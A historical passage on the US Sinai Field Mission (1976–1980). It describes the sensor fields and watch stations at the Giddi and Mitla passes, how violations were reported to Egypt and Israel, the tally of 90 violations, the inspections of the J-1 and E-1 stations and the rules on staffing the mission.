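None of these instruments worked in dust or fog. The mission tried an infrared camera that did, but it was a laboratory prototype and broke down too often in the desert. In 1978 the Americans tested two newer thermal imagers, which greatly improved observers' night vision. They decided not to buy them because delivery would have come shortly before the mission was due to end. In thick fog the operators therefore had only the sensor charts and the UN patrols.

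### Four fields and three watch stations

The Americans laid one sensor field at each end of each pass: Giddi East, Giddi West, Mitla East and Mitla West. Every field except Giddi West had a watch station that overlooked part of it. The stations were 10 to 30 km from the base camp, which stood on a plateau near the Giddi road.

The exact number of sensors is unknown, but Vannoni puts it at 200 to 300. A few were outside the four main fields, on the approaches to the surveillance stations, on minor roads between the passes and at a former Israeli tank park. When one of these fired, a patrol had to drive out from the base camp to investigate, which took 15 to 45 minutes.

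Giddi West had no station because of a mistake during construction. The base camp was supposed to overlook the western entrance and serve as its watch station. The survey team marked the site with rocks in December 1975, but when the builders arrived in January they could not find the rocks. The ground there was also poor for building, so they moved the camp east, where it had no view of the entrance. They had neither the time nor the supplies to add a fourth station. The terrain also blocked the sensors' radio signals, so the Americans had to relay them by microwave through Giddi East.

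This left one of the two entrances facing Egypt with sensors but no observers. According to *Genesis*, reports of intrusions there were slower and less accurate than those from the other fields.

The mission eventually covered the gap with a television camera that the technicians at Giddi East controlled remotely. The camera ran on solar panels and batteries and had a spotlight for use at night. It worked well at night, except in sandstorms and winter fog. Its first year cost no more than building and staffing a fourth station would have, and later years were expected to cost less.

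Vannoni dates the camera to 1977, while *Genesis* says it was fully operational by June 1978. The later date is more plausible, because *Genesis* traces the camera to a 1977 study, and the Army's Night Vision Laboratory then had to develop, test and install it. Work on the camera may have begun in 1977. Giddi West had no camera for at least its first ten months, and probably for more than two years.

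### Built in 28 days

The Americans faced a deadline of 22 February 1976, and the survey team had only three days to examine the ground. E-Systems signed its contract on 16 January, and the first of seven chartered Boeing 747s landed at Tel Aviv five days later. An advance party arrived at about the same time, numbering 31 people according to *Genesis* and 38 according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency.

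Work began on 23 January and often continued at night under floodlights. Israeli engineers cleared mines from around the passes, and four Army sensor specialists followed them and installed the four fields in four days. The whole system was running by 5 p.m. on 19 February, three days ahead of schedule.

The hurry caused other problems besides the missing station. The installers did not map the sensors clearly, so technicians later had trouble finding them for maintenance. The Americans mapped the fields again, but they never recovered a few of the sensors.

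The deadline also largely explains why the mission used old equipment. By mid-December the planners had concluded that only government stocks could supply the sensors in time. They compared the Defense Department's inventory with the survey team's findings on soil, terrain and animals, and chose mostly sensors that American forces had used in Southeast Asia during the Vietnam War. The exception was the strain cable, which an Army laboratory had developed.

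The old equipment was also simple to maintain. The Army laboratory replaced its sensors' original 60-day batteries with ones that could last up to 18 months, though Vannoni puts their actual life at about 12 months. Technicians only had to change batteries and electronic modules, and the mission kept a year's supply of both.

*Genesis* credits the equipment with an outstanding record, but its success in Vietnam is hard to confirm. GAO, the audit office of the U.S. Congress, studied the sensors used in Southeast Asia, found that combat reports gave an incomplete picture of the results, and concluded that an objective evaluation was not feasible. The equipment's performance in the Sinai is better evidence of how well it worked.

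All the sensors were unclassified and freely exportable. Neither *Genesis* nor Vannoni gives this as a reason for choosing them, but it must have helped. The mission left hundreds of devices in open desert between two armies, where anyone might dig one up. Losing one gave away no secrets, and the United States could tell both governments exactly what the devices could detect.

### Open signals and no tamper alarm

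The sensors sent unencrypted signals, so either army could have listened to them. This did little harm, because the Americans would report any violation to both governments anyway. Interference was a more serious risk, since someone could in principle have imitated a sensor's signal, or dug up the sensor and silenced it.

The seismic sensor originally had a disable function to protect against tampering. According to *TM 5-6350-255-13*, removing the end caps or turning the unit off without first setting its coded security switches triggered this function. The mission deactivated it. Vannoni, who calls it an auto-destruct capability, does not explain why. In a war, it would have stopped an enemy from reusing a captured sensor, but that was hardly a concern in the Sinai. It could also have ruined a sensor while a technician was changing the battery.

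Staff at the base camp could not check a sensor's condition remotely. A dead sensor and an empty road looked the same on the chart, so the Americans periodically sent people and vehicles through the fields to test the sensors.

These weaknesses were tolerable because the system had to detect an army. To cross undetected, a column of tanks would have had to disable several strings of sensors and then get past two people with binoculars. A sensor in a data centre would need far better protection because no one could check it by watching from a distance. Giddi West was the weakest point in the Sinai before the camera arrived. Someone who disabled the sensors there at night might have gone unnoticed until the next test, although UN soldiers still patrolled the area.

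### Camels, rodents and fog

Many things besides trucks set off the sensors, including earth tremors, sonic booms, low-flying helicopters, road repairs, artillery practice outside the buffer zone and UN soldiers jogging through the passes. Very heavy fog blocked the observers' view and sometimes activated the sensors too. A grazing camel or a herd of gazelles produced the same seismic pattern as a person on foot.

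Camels usually meant that Bedouin, who are nomadic herders, were nearby. Torgerson reported that 30 to 40 Bedouin had entered the watched area in one week in late 1976 as they moved north in search of water, about as many as the UN had previously counted in a month. By the time soldiers reached the spot, the Bedouin had often disappeared into the caves around the passes, so some detections were never confirmed. Once, a Bedouin fired a warning shot when Americans tried to move a camel out of a restricted area, and the Americans left the camel alone.

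Some problems had simple solutions. Rodents, attracted by dried sweat from the technicians' hands, gnawed the electrical connectors, causing false alarms and breakdowns. This happened much less once the technicians wore gloves. At Giddi West, Bedouin kept stealing the camera's 12-volt car batteries, which could also power their portable televisions. The Americans put the batteries in a locked enclosure and added a fence and a loudspeaker.

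The equipment was fairly reliable. Between 22 February and 30 August 1976, about 5% of it failed, according to internal maintenance reports that Vannoni cites. If there were already 200 to 300 sensors, that was 10 to 15 failures. Technicians replaced a failed sensor within 24 hours, and nearby sensors covered the gap until then.

The 5% figure measures only broken equipment. Neither Vannoni nor *Genesis* gives a rate for vehicles that crossed a working field unnoticed, and such a rate would have been hard to measure. The watch stations offered some check, since an operator who saw a truck that no sensor had registered would have known something was wrong.

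### Why the mission rejected a redesign

In early 1977 the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit that advised the mission on engineering, studied how to make the system cheaper and more effective. It set out four options:

1. Close the watch stations, monitor the ground sensors from one central place, and send a vehicle or aircraft to investigate each alarm.
2. Close the watch stations and identify intruders with remotely controlled video cameras.
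3. Keep the watch stations but replace the ground sensors with radar.
4. Close the watch stations and use both radar and remote cameras.

The first option was unworkable because of the authorised traffic. About 6,000 vehicles entered the sensor fields each month, so the Americans would have had to send out a patrol about every seven minutes. Radar with watch stations would probably have worked better in bad weather, but it cost more and had almost no other advantage. The two plans with remote cameras would have improved the system, used fewer people and saved money, but only if they ran for more than two years.

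The mission made no major changes, but it installed the Giddi West camera and, in February 1978, added a map display at the base camp with small bulbs that lit up as sensors fired. *Genesis* presents this display as an improvement that let an officer locate an intruder at a glance. Vannoni says the Americans used it mainly for briefings and as a backup, and that the paper charts stayed in use until the end.

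The camera at Giddi West became fully operational in June 1978, and the sensors shut down in January 1980. Two years was a long time to spend installing equipment for a mission that existed only because of an interim agreement. If a complete redesign had taken as long to install, it would have run for less than 20 months, too short a time to justify its cost.

Besides cost, the desire to keep Americans visible was probably a reason for not replacing the watch stations with cameras. The Defense Department had advised from the start that the sensors could work remotely, without watch stations and with far fewer than 200 people. GAO's *An Evaluation of the U.S. Early Warning System in the Sinai* (1977), which Vannoni quotes, found that technology could always have reduced the staff, but that the desire for "a credible U.S. presence" had consistently outweighed this. Mission officials told the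 auditors that the presence of Americans had mattered more than the surveillance during the negotiations. Cameras would have removed the Americans from the places where both armies could see them.

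## What happened when the Americans reported a violation?

When the Americans identified a violation, they sent the same written report to Egypt, Israel and the UN simultaneously. The report could arrive within five minutes. UNEF II then dealt with the intruder, and the Joint Commission handled any dispute. The Americans reported 90 violations between February 1976 and January 1980. According to *Genesis of the U.S. Sinai Support Mission*, all were minor and none showed hostile intent.

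### From the watch station to Cairo and Jerusalem

A report passed through these steps:

1. **Identification:** The operators at a watch station worked out what had entered the area. If they could not, a UN patrol went to find out.
2. **Alert:** The watch station radioed the base camp and backed up the call with a message by teletype, a machine that sent typed text.
3. **Report:** The State Department officer on duty at the base camp wrote and signed the report, which described the intrusion and gave the mission's analysis. Employees of E-Systems, the contractor, could help but did not sign.
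4. **Transmission:** Several teletype machines sent the same English text simultaneously to Egypt's war ministry in Cairo, Israel's defence liaison office in Jerusalem, the UN's chief coordinator in Jerusalem and UNEF II's headquarters in Ismailia. The American missions in both countries also received it.
5. **Settlement:** The Joint Commission took up the violation at its next meeting.

The Americans tried to identify an intruder before they reported it. Roberts, the mission's deputy director, told ADST that reporting a violation without giving its cause would have raised "much more alarm than we settled". The planners had expected tanks, attack aircraft and large numbers of soldiers, which would have been easy to recognise. The actual intruders were mostly light vehicles, camels and a few people on foot, and the Americans sometimes had to send staff into the desert at night to check.

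UN patrols did not always find the intruder. Torgerson reported that the Ghanaian battalion around the passes in December 1976 had been there only two months and did not know desert scouting. *Genesis* adds that UN soldiers had poor radios and were understandably reluctant to leave the roads for ground that might be mined.

The system could report a violation in as little as five minutes, but neither *Genesis* nor Vannoni gives an average. Speed mattered most for aircraft, because a military jet could fly from the Sinai to either capital in a few minutes. Roberts recalled that the UN commander might need two or three days to report on an aircraft, since his five national contingents often disagreed about its type, its route or whether it had been there. Even if Roberts exaggerated, a commander who had to reconcile five accounts would have been slower than one duty officer.

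### Why the reports were written and identical

American planners first intended to send reports only to the two surveillance stations and UNEF II's headquarters. Operators at the stations would have passed them on to their governments in Hebrew and Arabic. Egypt and Israel rejected this plan and insisted on direct teletype lines to their defence ministries.

*Genesis* explains that they wanted rapid and certain contact in times of tension. The direct lines also removed a risk in the original plan, under which a slow or careless translator at one station could have left the two ministries with different accounts of the same event. Because identical texts arrived together, neither government had reason to suspect that the other had received an earlier or gentler version.

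The mission preferred teletype to the telephone because teletype left an instant written record and reduced the risk of misunderstanding. It used its teletype circuits with the two governments only for alerts, and handled maintenance and administration over voice circuits. The line to Cairo was the less reliable of the two because a relay site under Egyptian control sometimes lost power. The Americans eventually installed two wind-driven generators there.

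The sensor charts were kept for less time than the reports. According to Vannoni, E-Systems kept them while an incident remained open and otherwise destroyed them after 30 days. The Joint Commission met monthly, so the charts should still have existed when a government first raised a recent incident there.

### Why the Americans did not enforce the rules

Under Sinai II, UNEF II was responsible for stopping intruders. The Americans had so few people, armed only with small arms, that they could not have stopped an armoured column anyway. Congress had approved the mission reluctantly and would probably not have approved one that had to confront Egyptian or Israeli troops.

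The division of work also protected the Americans' neutrality. Someone who physically stops a patrol has to decide how much force to use and when to let the patrol go, and either government could call those decisions biased. The Americans only had to decide whether a rule had been broken. They applied the rules strictly. According to *Genesis*, a violation "either occurs or does not occur", so the duty officer did not have to judge whether an Israeli jeep had crossed the line by accident.

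The Americans went further at least once. After an American officer saw a banned bazooka at J-1, the Israeli surveillance station, the mission closed the station's gate until Israel handed the weapon over that evening. Roberts admitted to ADST that they had no written authority to do this, but he thought a monitor would soon lose its influence if a party could ignore its findings. He may have been right, but the tactic worked because the Americans already controlled the gate, and they had no similar control over a patrol in the open desert.

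### What the Joint Commission did

Article VI of Sinai II set up the Joint Commission to "consider any problem arising from this Agreement" and to help UNEF II carry out its mandate. Its chairman was the UN's chief coordinator, the Finnish general Ensio Siilasvuo. It met every month in the buffer zone, and also whenever a party asked. According to Vannoni, it had four main tasks:

- to supervise the carrying out of the agreement;
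- to coordinate military movements;
- to evaluate reports from UNEF II and the other observers, and try to resolve violations;
- to draw up the schedule of inspections.

Article VI gave the commission no power to punish anyone. A government dissatisfied with the result could appeal to Washington, which had promised to consult both sides about violations.

Vannoni writes that the commission resolved all the violations easily, but it seems unlikely that the guilty party usually accepted the blame. Roberts told ADST that the Americans "almost never got the Israelis to admit to a violation". Israeli officers in the field stood by their men, and their reports went up the chain of command and disappeared into the defence ministry. The Americans tried to get around this by also reporting through a liaison officer with access to the prime minister's office, but they seldom got an acknowledgement.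 Egyptian officers were more inclined to admit a violation and cite extenuating circumstances.

A violation probably counted as "resolved" once the intruder had left and neither government wanted to pursue the matter. That was enough when a jeep had strayed over an invisible line, but the procedure was never tested by a violation that one side intended to continue.

### Ninety violations in four years

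Vannoni and *Genesis* give the same totals for the period in which the sensors operated:

| Attributed to | Violations reported |
|---|---|
| Israel | 67 |
| Egypt | 2 |
| Unidentified aircraft | 19 |
| Unidentified people | 2 |
| **Total** | **90** |

The Americans reported an average of one violation every 16 days. They reported vehicles, people or aircraft that entered the area without permission or without an American escort. They also reported reconnaissance aircraft that strayed over the middle line of the buffer zone or made more passes than the schedule allowed. Two of the violations were Egyptian, and both involved prohibited weapons.

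None of the violations involved an unidentified vehicle, which suggests that the watch stations did their main job well. William Kontos, who directed the operation from Washington, told ADST that the mission handled air violations less well than ground ones. According to Wayne White, a liaison officer there in 1978 and 1979, officers at different posts took compass bearings on an aircraft and sent them to the base camp, where staff worked out its course. The officers' skill with a compass varied, and one of White's predecessors had scratched the compass points into wet concrete outside the American hut at E-1, the Egyptian station, so that he would not need to use one.

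Two staff members remembered more Israeli violations than the official count of 67. Roberts remembered 71 by the time he left, well before the sensors shut down. Russell Sveda, a liaison officer from late 1977 to early 1979, remembered a report of 80. Both remembered two Egyptian violations. The official figure is more reliable because both were speaking many years later. They may also have counted as Israeli some of the aircraft that the official record lists as unidentified.

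The count also leaves out most of the people who entered the area without permission. Dozens of Bedouin sometimes entered in a single week, yet the official record for four years lists only two violations by unidentified people. The Americans evidently treated Bedouin as a matter for the UN and did not report each one as a violation. This was sensible, since the Bedouin had never agreed to Sinai II, but it shows that even a strict rule required judgement about whom it covered.

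### Why three-quarters of them were Israeli

The usual explanation for the imbalance is geography. The watched area began right at the Israeli line but well short of the Egyptian one, so an Egyptian patrol could cross its line without coming near a sensor. Israel's limited-force zone was also very thin, and its two edges almost met near the Giddi East watch station, which left Israeli troops little room for error. Vannoni traces this to last-minute compromises in the 1975 talks. At first, nobody had marked the lines clearly on the ground.

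Geography explains the crossings on the ground better than those in the air, because both air forces had to respect the same middle line. Sveda told ADST that most of the 80 Israeli violations he remembered were by aircraft. If he was right, another likely factor is that many more Israeli than Egyptian aircraft were nearby, since Israel trained its pilots over the Sinai and had an air base about 40 km from the American camp.

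Roberts attributed the difference to national character. He said Israelis would drive into the desert to picnic or explore despite signs and barriers, while Egyptians kept to the rules. Other American staff said much the same, but the two armies' circumstances differed because Egyptian soldiers had less opportunity to break a rule in front of an American.

The American figures also do not show that Egypt kept the agreement better overall. Israel took other complaints to the UN while Rabin was still prime minister. JTA's *Egyptian Violations of Sinai Accord Viewed As Technical Ones* reported an Israeli accusation that Egypt had 16 battalions in the Sinai, twice the number the agreement allowed. Israel also complained of helicopter flights over the buffer zone and of Bedouin crossing it from north to south.

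The battalions would have been a much larger breach than a stray jeep, but the Americans could not have counted them because the sensors did not cover the Egyptian limited-force zone. Israeli defence ministry sources called the violations technical. Rabin said that Egypt was generally observing the agreement but had violations to correct, according to JTA's *Peres Discusses Egyptian Truce Violations with UN Commander*.

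### Deliberate tests

Some of the intrusions were deliberate. Vannoni cites operators' anecdotes that both sides tested the system to see how well it worked and whether it was impartial. The detailed accounts in the ADST interviews all concern Israel. White recalled that Israeli units drove vehicles quietly up dry valleys in fog or heavy rain to see whether anyone would notice. During a three-day storm in the winter of 1978–79, one group got about a mile (1.6 km) into the buffer zone. An Argentine major serving with the UN found the tracks, and White went out to report on them.

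When Sveda's colleagues confronted an Israeli general with the list of violations, he told Sveda that Israel tested the Americans' monitoring because it was too small a country to take it on trust. He compared Israel to people who see a "Wet Paint" sign on a bench and have to touch the bench. He added that the Americans had missed a lot of violations. He may have been exaggerating to excuse the ones they had caught, but he was in a better position than they were to know how many there had been.

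If the general's explanation was sincere, Israel committed some of the 67 violations to test its own warning system. Each time the Americans caught an Israeli vehicle, Israel learned that they were awake and willing to report a friendly country. Roberts also thought that even minor catches helped to prove that the system worked. The proof was incomplete because tests near the Israeli line mainly covered the eastern sensor fields. An Egyptian attack would have reached the western fields first, including Giddi West, which had no watch station.

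### Why Israel tolerated the record

Israel had other reasons to put up with a record that made it look much worse than Egypt. The reports carried no penalty, and Israel could deny them. The mission and the two governments handled disputes through private channels, so an Israeli officer did not have to back down in public. Israel also had its own complaints against Egypt, so the Joint Commission heard a more balanced set of accusations than the American figures suggest.

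The imbalance was also partly a result of Israel's own request to keep its army close to the passes, since troops that close to the line were bound to cross it more often. Moving the line back would have reduced violations, but Israel would have had to give up more ground. A few dozen reports of minor crossings were a minor drawback compared with the benefit of early warning of an Egyptian column. Israel might have been much less patient if the reports had led automatically to cuts in American aid.

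### Gunfire, blasting and distant lights

The Americans were also useful when no violation had occurred. In the early months, Israeli small-arms practice and Egyptian construction blasting each made the other side fear that fighting had resumed. The mission quickly identified the noises and told both governments. Vannoni says this averted what might have been serious incidents.

Both armies then began to use the mission to warn each other of artillery practice, small-arms fire and manoeuvres near the buffer zone, a task Sinai II had not given the Americans. *Genesis* explains that the warnings reduced tension because the Americans could also confirm what was happening. An army that heard guns could check whether the other side had announced an exercise and, if still unsure, ask the mission.

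Roberts told ADST about a more dangerous mistake. At about nine one evening, roughly a year after the mission began, an Israeli major phoned to complain that three Egyptian helicopters were inside the buffer zone. He had already reported them to Tel Aviv and threatened to shoot them down. The Americans checked the sensors, which a low-flying helicopter would have set off, and found no sign of an intrusion. Staff at one watch station could see blinking red lights, but about 30 miles (48 km) to the west, over the Suez Canal.

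The major did not believe them and said he had asked for further instructions. The Americans then telephoned J-1, where the Israeli staff had been watching the same lights for some time, and asked them to tell Tel Aviv what they saw. The Americans already thought the major was probably wrong because the sensors had registered nothing, but it was the Israeli observers' report to his superiors that settled the matter.

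The Americans could make the same error. They once thought a light was right at their perimeter fence, but after two days of taking bearings they traced it to a bulb in a Ghanaian tent eight miles (13 km) away. The light seemed to blink whenever someone opened the tent flap.

Another incident shows why it was prudent to have a government officer sign the reports. During an authorised Israeli exercise, a machine gun pointing the wrong way hit the roof of the American headquarters for 10 to 15 minutes. White searched the roof the next morning for evidence to support a protest and found none. Two hours later a contractor told him he had not looked hard enough. White went back up and found more than 100 rounds, some badly corroded, which had evidently come from someone's collection of battlefield souvenirs. He connected the episode with the hostility some contractors felt towards Israelis, though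 it may have been partly a joke. A protest based on those rounds would have damaged the mission's reputation for accuracy.

### One reported violation for every 3,200 activations

The sensors operated for 1,433 days. At Vannoni's average of 200 activations a day, they were activated about 287,000 times, or roughly 3,200 times for each of the 90 reported violations.

The operators monitored four sensor fields, so 200 activations a day averaged about two an hour in each field, and nearly all of them were harmless.

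Most of these activations were correct detections of authorised vehicles. The roughly 6,000 vehicles a month come to about 200 a day, which accounts for almost the whole figure. The ratio is therefore not a false-alarm rate, which would measure how often a sensor fired when there was nothing to detect.

That match also suggests that the figure is a count of passing vehicles, as *Genesis* implies when it refers to "200 vehicles or other objects". One truck could set off several sensors. If each vehicle set off six, for example, the sensors would have fired about 1.7 million times, with one violation for every 19,000 firings.

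The 90 violations are also a poor measure of what the ground sensors detected. Observers generally detected aircraft by eye, and the two Egyptian cases involved weapons. Excluding these 21 cases leaves at most 69 violations that a ground sensor could have detected first, or one for every 4,200 activations. The true number was probably lower, because some of the 67 Israeli violations also involved aircraft.

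The ratio also leaves out any intruders the Americans missed. The tracks in the storm and the Israeli general's remark suggest that they missed some, but nobody knows how many. E-Systems had destroyed most of the charts after 30 days, so later investigators could not search them for overlooked intrusions.

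## How did Americans inspect intelligence stations without learning their secrets?

The Americans checked the two surveillance stations, J-1 and E-1, by counting people, vehicles and weapons. They had no authority to find out how well the electronic equipment worked. A State Department officer watched each gate day and night, and a small party inspected each station about once a month. Israel and Egypt treated the type and capability of their equipment as classified, but they gave the inspectors access to every part of the stations.

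### The limits on each station

Sinai II left each country a station so that it could watch the other's army for itself. Each station occupied about two square miles (5 km²), and the rules were identical for both. *Genesis of the U.S. Sinai Support Mission* gives four main limits:

| Limit | How the Americans checked it |
|---|---|
| No more than 250 technical and administrative staff | Counts at the gate and during inspections |
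| No more than 18 vehicles, for administration and maintenance | Counts at the gate and during inspections |
| Only light arms, for self-defence | Searches at the gate and during inspections |
| No activity except visual and electronic surveillance | Inspections |

Two American officials later remembered stricter limits. Roberts told ADST that each station could have only 150 people, and Kontos said that nobody there could have any weapons. *Genesis* is more reliable on the limits because it draws on a detailed history that Kontos commissioned while he was running the operation.

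An officer could check the first three limits without understanding anything about electronics. He could see that a station had 19 vehicles, for example, without knowing the range of its receivers. The fourth limit was much harder to check.

### Two officers at the gate

Each gate had a small building where an American liaison officer shared living quarters with an Israeli or Egyptian officer. The Americans took turns at the gates and also served as watch officers at the base camp.

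A convoy going to either station passed through several checks:

1. UN soldiers stopped it at the edge of the buffer zone, counted the passengers and looked for unauthorised weapons.
2. The UN told the American operations centre that the convoy was coming, and the watch officer there told the liaison officer what to expect and why.
3. Sensors on the access road detected the vehicles as they approached, and the base camp alerted the liaison officer again.
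4. At the gate, the liaison officer inspected the convoy and logged the people, vehicles and weapons. An English-speaking officer from the host country accompanied him throughout.

Two organisations therefore counted the same convoy, so a difference between their counts would have shown that someone or something had joined or left it on the way.

The liaison officer compared what he saw with an inventory the Americans had made of each station on 22 February 1976, the day the mission officially began work. They later updated it to include acceptable changes. From this, he could keep a running total by adding arrivals and subtracting departures.

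The order of arrivals and departures also mattered. According to Roberts, about 100 of J-1's staff went home for the Sabbath every Friday, in eight or more trucks, and about 100 others replaced them. If 200 people were at the station and the replacements entered before anyone left, the station would briefly hold 300 people, 50 over the limit.

Some searches were quite thorough. Sveda, the former liaison officer, told ADST that he sometimes opened the engine compartments of Egypt's Soviet-built trucks, supposedly to look for weapons. He admitted that he was really looking for the small kerosene lamps that the Soviets had fitted to keep the engines from freezing, which the Egyptians told him were for making tea.

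The most common problem was late convoys. Sinai II banned movement to and from the stations at night except in an emergency, and the liaison officer might have to check that a medical emergency was real. The UN and the Americans turned back convoys that would arrive after the deadline.

Roberts remembered several Egyptian trucks failing to get up the last steep slope to E-1 in time. The Americans closed the gate and called a violation. Then, without mentioning it on the radio or telephone, they sent blankets and hot food to the soldiers who had to sleep in the trucks.

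Liaison officers who lived with their hosts might become friendly with them and be reluctant to report them. Sveda cooked kosher Chinese food for the Israeli soldiers at his post. But the duty roster changed so often that the liaison officers rarely knew who would be on duty more than a day or two ahead, which made it hard to schedule a questionable convoy for a lenient officer's shift. Sveda had not thought of this advantage until his interviewer raised it, so it may have been accidental.

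### Inspections inside the stations

The mission's director, his deputy or the operations chief led each inspection, with a party of up to four people. They usually gave at least a day's notice but could arrive unannounced. On arrival, the leader told the station commander what they wanted to see. They could inspect all or part of the station, check one rule or all of them, and take as long as they liked.

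The results went into the mission's daily report to Washington. The Americans reported any violation immediately, as they did at the passes.

Some of the surprise inspections were largely expected. Sveda described one at J-1 that included a lunch for about a dozen guests from Tel Aviv and the American camp. The gate stayed closed during an inspection, and only Sveda could make exceptions. When an Israeli general arrived late, Sveda's Israeli counterpart said Sveda had to let him in. Sveda refused. After 15 or 20 minutes of calls to Tel Aviv and Jerusalem, the Israeli officer conceded that the decision was Sveda's and said "please", and Sveda let the general in.

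An inspection whose visitors were listed in advance was unlikely to catch anyone hiding anything. But the liaison officer searched everything that left by the gate, which made advance notice less of a weakness than it seems. Staff who wanted to get rid of a banned weapon before an inspection had to hide it inside the station or carry it out over the hills.

The Americans did not routinely watch the rest of the perimeter. Vannoni explains that the terrain was too rough for anyone to bring in much equipment that way. A few men might have carried rifles across on foot, but artillery would have had to come up the road. Both stations were also visible from the American base camp.

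### Weapons at J-1

Nicholas Thorne, the mission's first director, inspected both stations on 22 February 1976. At J-1 he found several weapons that the Americans considered violations. Israel removed them before a follow-up inspection three days later.

This could have been an oversight, since the Israeli army was completing its withdrawal from the passes that same day. But Roberts told ADST he learned much later that Israel had stockpiled illegal weapons at J-1 before the Americans arrived, in case the agreement failed. Senior Israelis had therefore known about the bazooka that led the Americans to close the gate.

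Roberts joined the mission in June 1976, so the bazooka appeared at least three months after the first inspection. If it came from the old stockpile, inspectors had probably missed it several times, which is plausible because a handful of people had to search a large site, much of it underground.

The Americans found the bazooka by chance. A pickup truck was bringing food to the Israeli guards at the gate when the liaison officer walked over to greet the driver and saw the weapon in the back, next to the pots. The driver denied having it and drove away. The station's commander then produced a length of tubing with a plastic shield and a handle, and said it was a training dummy and was what the officer had seen.

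The liaison officer was a former Marine who had served in Vietnam, and he had seen the bazooka from less than four feet (1.2 metres) away, with his hand on the side of the truck. Roberts believed him, and Israel confirmed his account that evening by surrendering the real weapon. Because he was at the gate every day, the officer had seen something that the inspections had apparently missed.

A few hidden anti-tank weapons posed little threat to Egypt. They would most likely have been used to defend an isolated station that the Israeli army could not reach without breaking the agreement. But they exposed a weakness in the inventory, which relied on the first inspection to find anything already inside the gate.

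Kontos recalled that both Egypt and Israel occasionally tried to take guns past the American officers and always claimed to have brought them by accident.

### Egypt's construction crews

At first, E-1 had too many builders. Israel had built J-1 years before, but Egypt had to build E-1 from nothing, and its civilian workers began under UN escort while Israel still held the area. Vannoni quotes a Swedish officer who described Swedish soldiers guarding an Egyptian building site in Israeli-occupied territory and waiting for American technicians.

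The protocol to Sinai II allowed Egypt to send in a construction team, but the team exceeded the limits on workers and vehicles, which led to a disagreement about what the protocol meant. The two governments settled it by allowing up to 100 people to enter each station during daylight. The new rule also applied to Israel's station, J-1, although Egypt was the one that had needed it.

The builders were presumably harmless, and a liaison officer could easily have ignored the extra ones. But if Israel had found out, it would have had reason to doubt his later counts. The Americans left it to the two governments to change the rule, so they did not have to decide which breaches were acceptable.

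### Checking compliance without measuring capability

The Americans went into the stations to confirm that no prohibited military capability was present. According to Vannoni, they had no charter to determine anything else. An inspector in a room full of receivers could confirm that it contained no missile launcher, but it was not his job to find out which signals the receivers could pick up.

This mattered because any violation report went to the other side. If the Americans had described J-1's equipment in a report, they would have given Egypt valuable intelligence. From a report that J-1 had a banned weapon or too many vehicles, Egypt could learn that Israel was violating the agreement, but very little about what the station could intercept.

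The arrangement worked only because none of the four limits required the Americans to measure the range or sensitivity of the equipment. If Sinai II had limited how far the stations could listen, the Americans would have had to test the receivers and would have learned what both governments wanted to hide.

The restriction to surveillance was the weak point. Sveda told ADST that Israel directed all its flight training over the Sinai from J-1. If he was right, the station was arguably doing more than surveillance, and equipment that could direct training flights might also have been able to direct an attack. An inspector with no authority to assess the equipment could hardly have proved what it was for, and a rule about how a data centre may use its chips would raise the same difficulty.

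Despite their lack of authority, the American inspectors formed some general idea of what each station could do. Kontos described J-1 as full of the latest listening and detection equipment, and E-1 as much more primitive. Sveda and his colleagues called J-1 the "Death Star", after the space station in *Star Wars*.

### What Israel may have removed

Israel may not have trusted this arrangement completely. According to Vannoni, members of the mission believed Israel had probably removed any truly sensitive equipment from J-1 before the agreement took effect. Vannoni finds this likely because neither country would have wanted inspectors to see its most advanced equipment. This is an inference, and he cites no record of the removal.

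Kontos and Sveda's descriptions of J-1 are weak evidence against it, because neither man was there to assess the equipment and the station could have impressed them even without its best devices. Siilasvuo, the UN's chief coordinator, wrote that Israel's devices were much more advanced than the Americans' own, but most of the American sensors dated from the Vietnam War, so they were a low standard for comparison.

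Israel also had a reason unrelated to inspections for removing secret equipment from J-1. After the withdrawal, the Israeli army no longer surrounded the station, so in a war Egypt might have captured it quickly and taken whatever was inside.

If the belief is correct, Israel gave up some of the intelligence it could have gathered from its best position in the Sinai. It could have moved the equipment to aircraft or to hills behind its new line, so the loss may have been small. The station was still useful because its staff could see deep into Egyptian territory.

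The removal would have harmed Egypt very little. Egypt had no right to a well-equipped J-1, and a weaker station would have collected less information about the Egyptian army. The main risk for Egypt was that Israel, with poorer information, might mistake an exercise for an attack. The removal would not have undermined the inspections either, because the Americans were looking for banned items and Israel was free to take permitted ones away.

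Egypt had less chance of hiding its equipment from the Americans, because the United States had paid to build and equip E-1 and probably already knew much of what was inside. The limited inspections mainly helped Egypt by keeping those details out of reports to Israel.

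## Who was allowed to serve as a monitor?

Only American civilians could work for the Sinai Field Mission, and nobody on active duty with the armed forces or an intelligence agency could help run it. Most of these restrictions came from Washington. But when the United States asked in 1977 whether people from other countries could fill some of the jobs, Egypt and Israel both refused. The MFO later recruited soldiers from many countries, but its inspectors were still American.

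### What Congress required

President Ford signed Public Law 94-110 on 13 October 1975, after the House of Representatives had passed it by 341 votes to 69 and the Senate by 70 to 18. It approved the U.S. Proposal, with its limit of 200 American civilians. According to *Genesis of the U.S. Sinai Support Mission*, Congress added three conditions:

- Its approval covered only the early warning system and none of the administration's other promises to Egypt or Israel.
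- The Americans had to leave immediately if fighting resumed, or if both houses of Congress voted that they were in danger or no longer needed.
- The president had to report at least every six months on the mission, and on whether other nationals or new technology could replace some or all of the Americans.

The second condition weakened the guarantee that Israel had bargained for in August, because Congress could now pull the Americans out too.

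The mission exceeded the limit of 200 for about six weeks in May and June 1976, when it needed extra construction workers. GAO reviewed the period up to July 1976 and still found that the mission had met the resolution's terms, probably because the limit applied only to permanent staff, as *Genesis* describes it. The number of Americans fell to 172 by 4 July 1976 and to 160 by 1978.

### Who counted as a civilian?

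The planners still had to decide whether the mission could use a serving intelligence analyst or a retired colonel. George Aldrich, the State Department's acting legal adviser, answered on 10 November 1975. He relied on the debates in Congress, what officials had told Congress, and the War Powers Resolution of 1973, which restricts the president's power to send American forces into hostilities.

Aldrich advised that active members of the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and the Defense Department could not take part in operating the system. They could, however, help set it up, and could enter the Sinai to do so until the mission officially began work. Retired soldiers and intelligence officers could serve in the field if they had retired before 13 October 1975, the day Public Law 94-110 took effect, and had not retired in order to join.

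Without the cut-off date, the Pentagon could have retired an officer and sent him to the passes as a civilian a week later.

McManaway, who led the planning in Washington, remembered a different rule. He told ADST in 1993 that former soldiers had to have been retired for at least a year. Aldrich's version is more reliable because *Genesis* sets out his advice in detail and dates it.

Frank Maestrone, who directed the mission from Washington between 1980 and 1982, told ADST that he took care never to choose retired intelligence officers, although no written rule barred them. He did hire retired soldiers, because they could recognise tanks and aircraft. Thorne was a former Marine Corps colonel who had become a diplomat.

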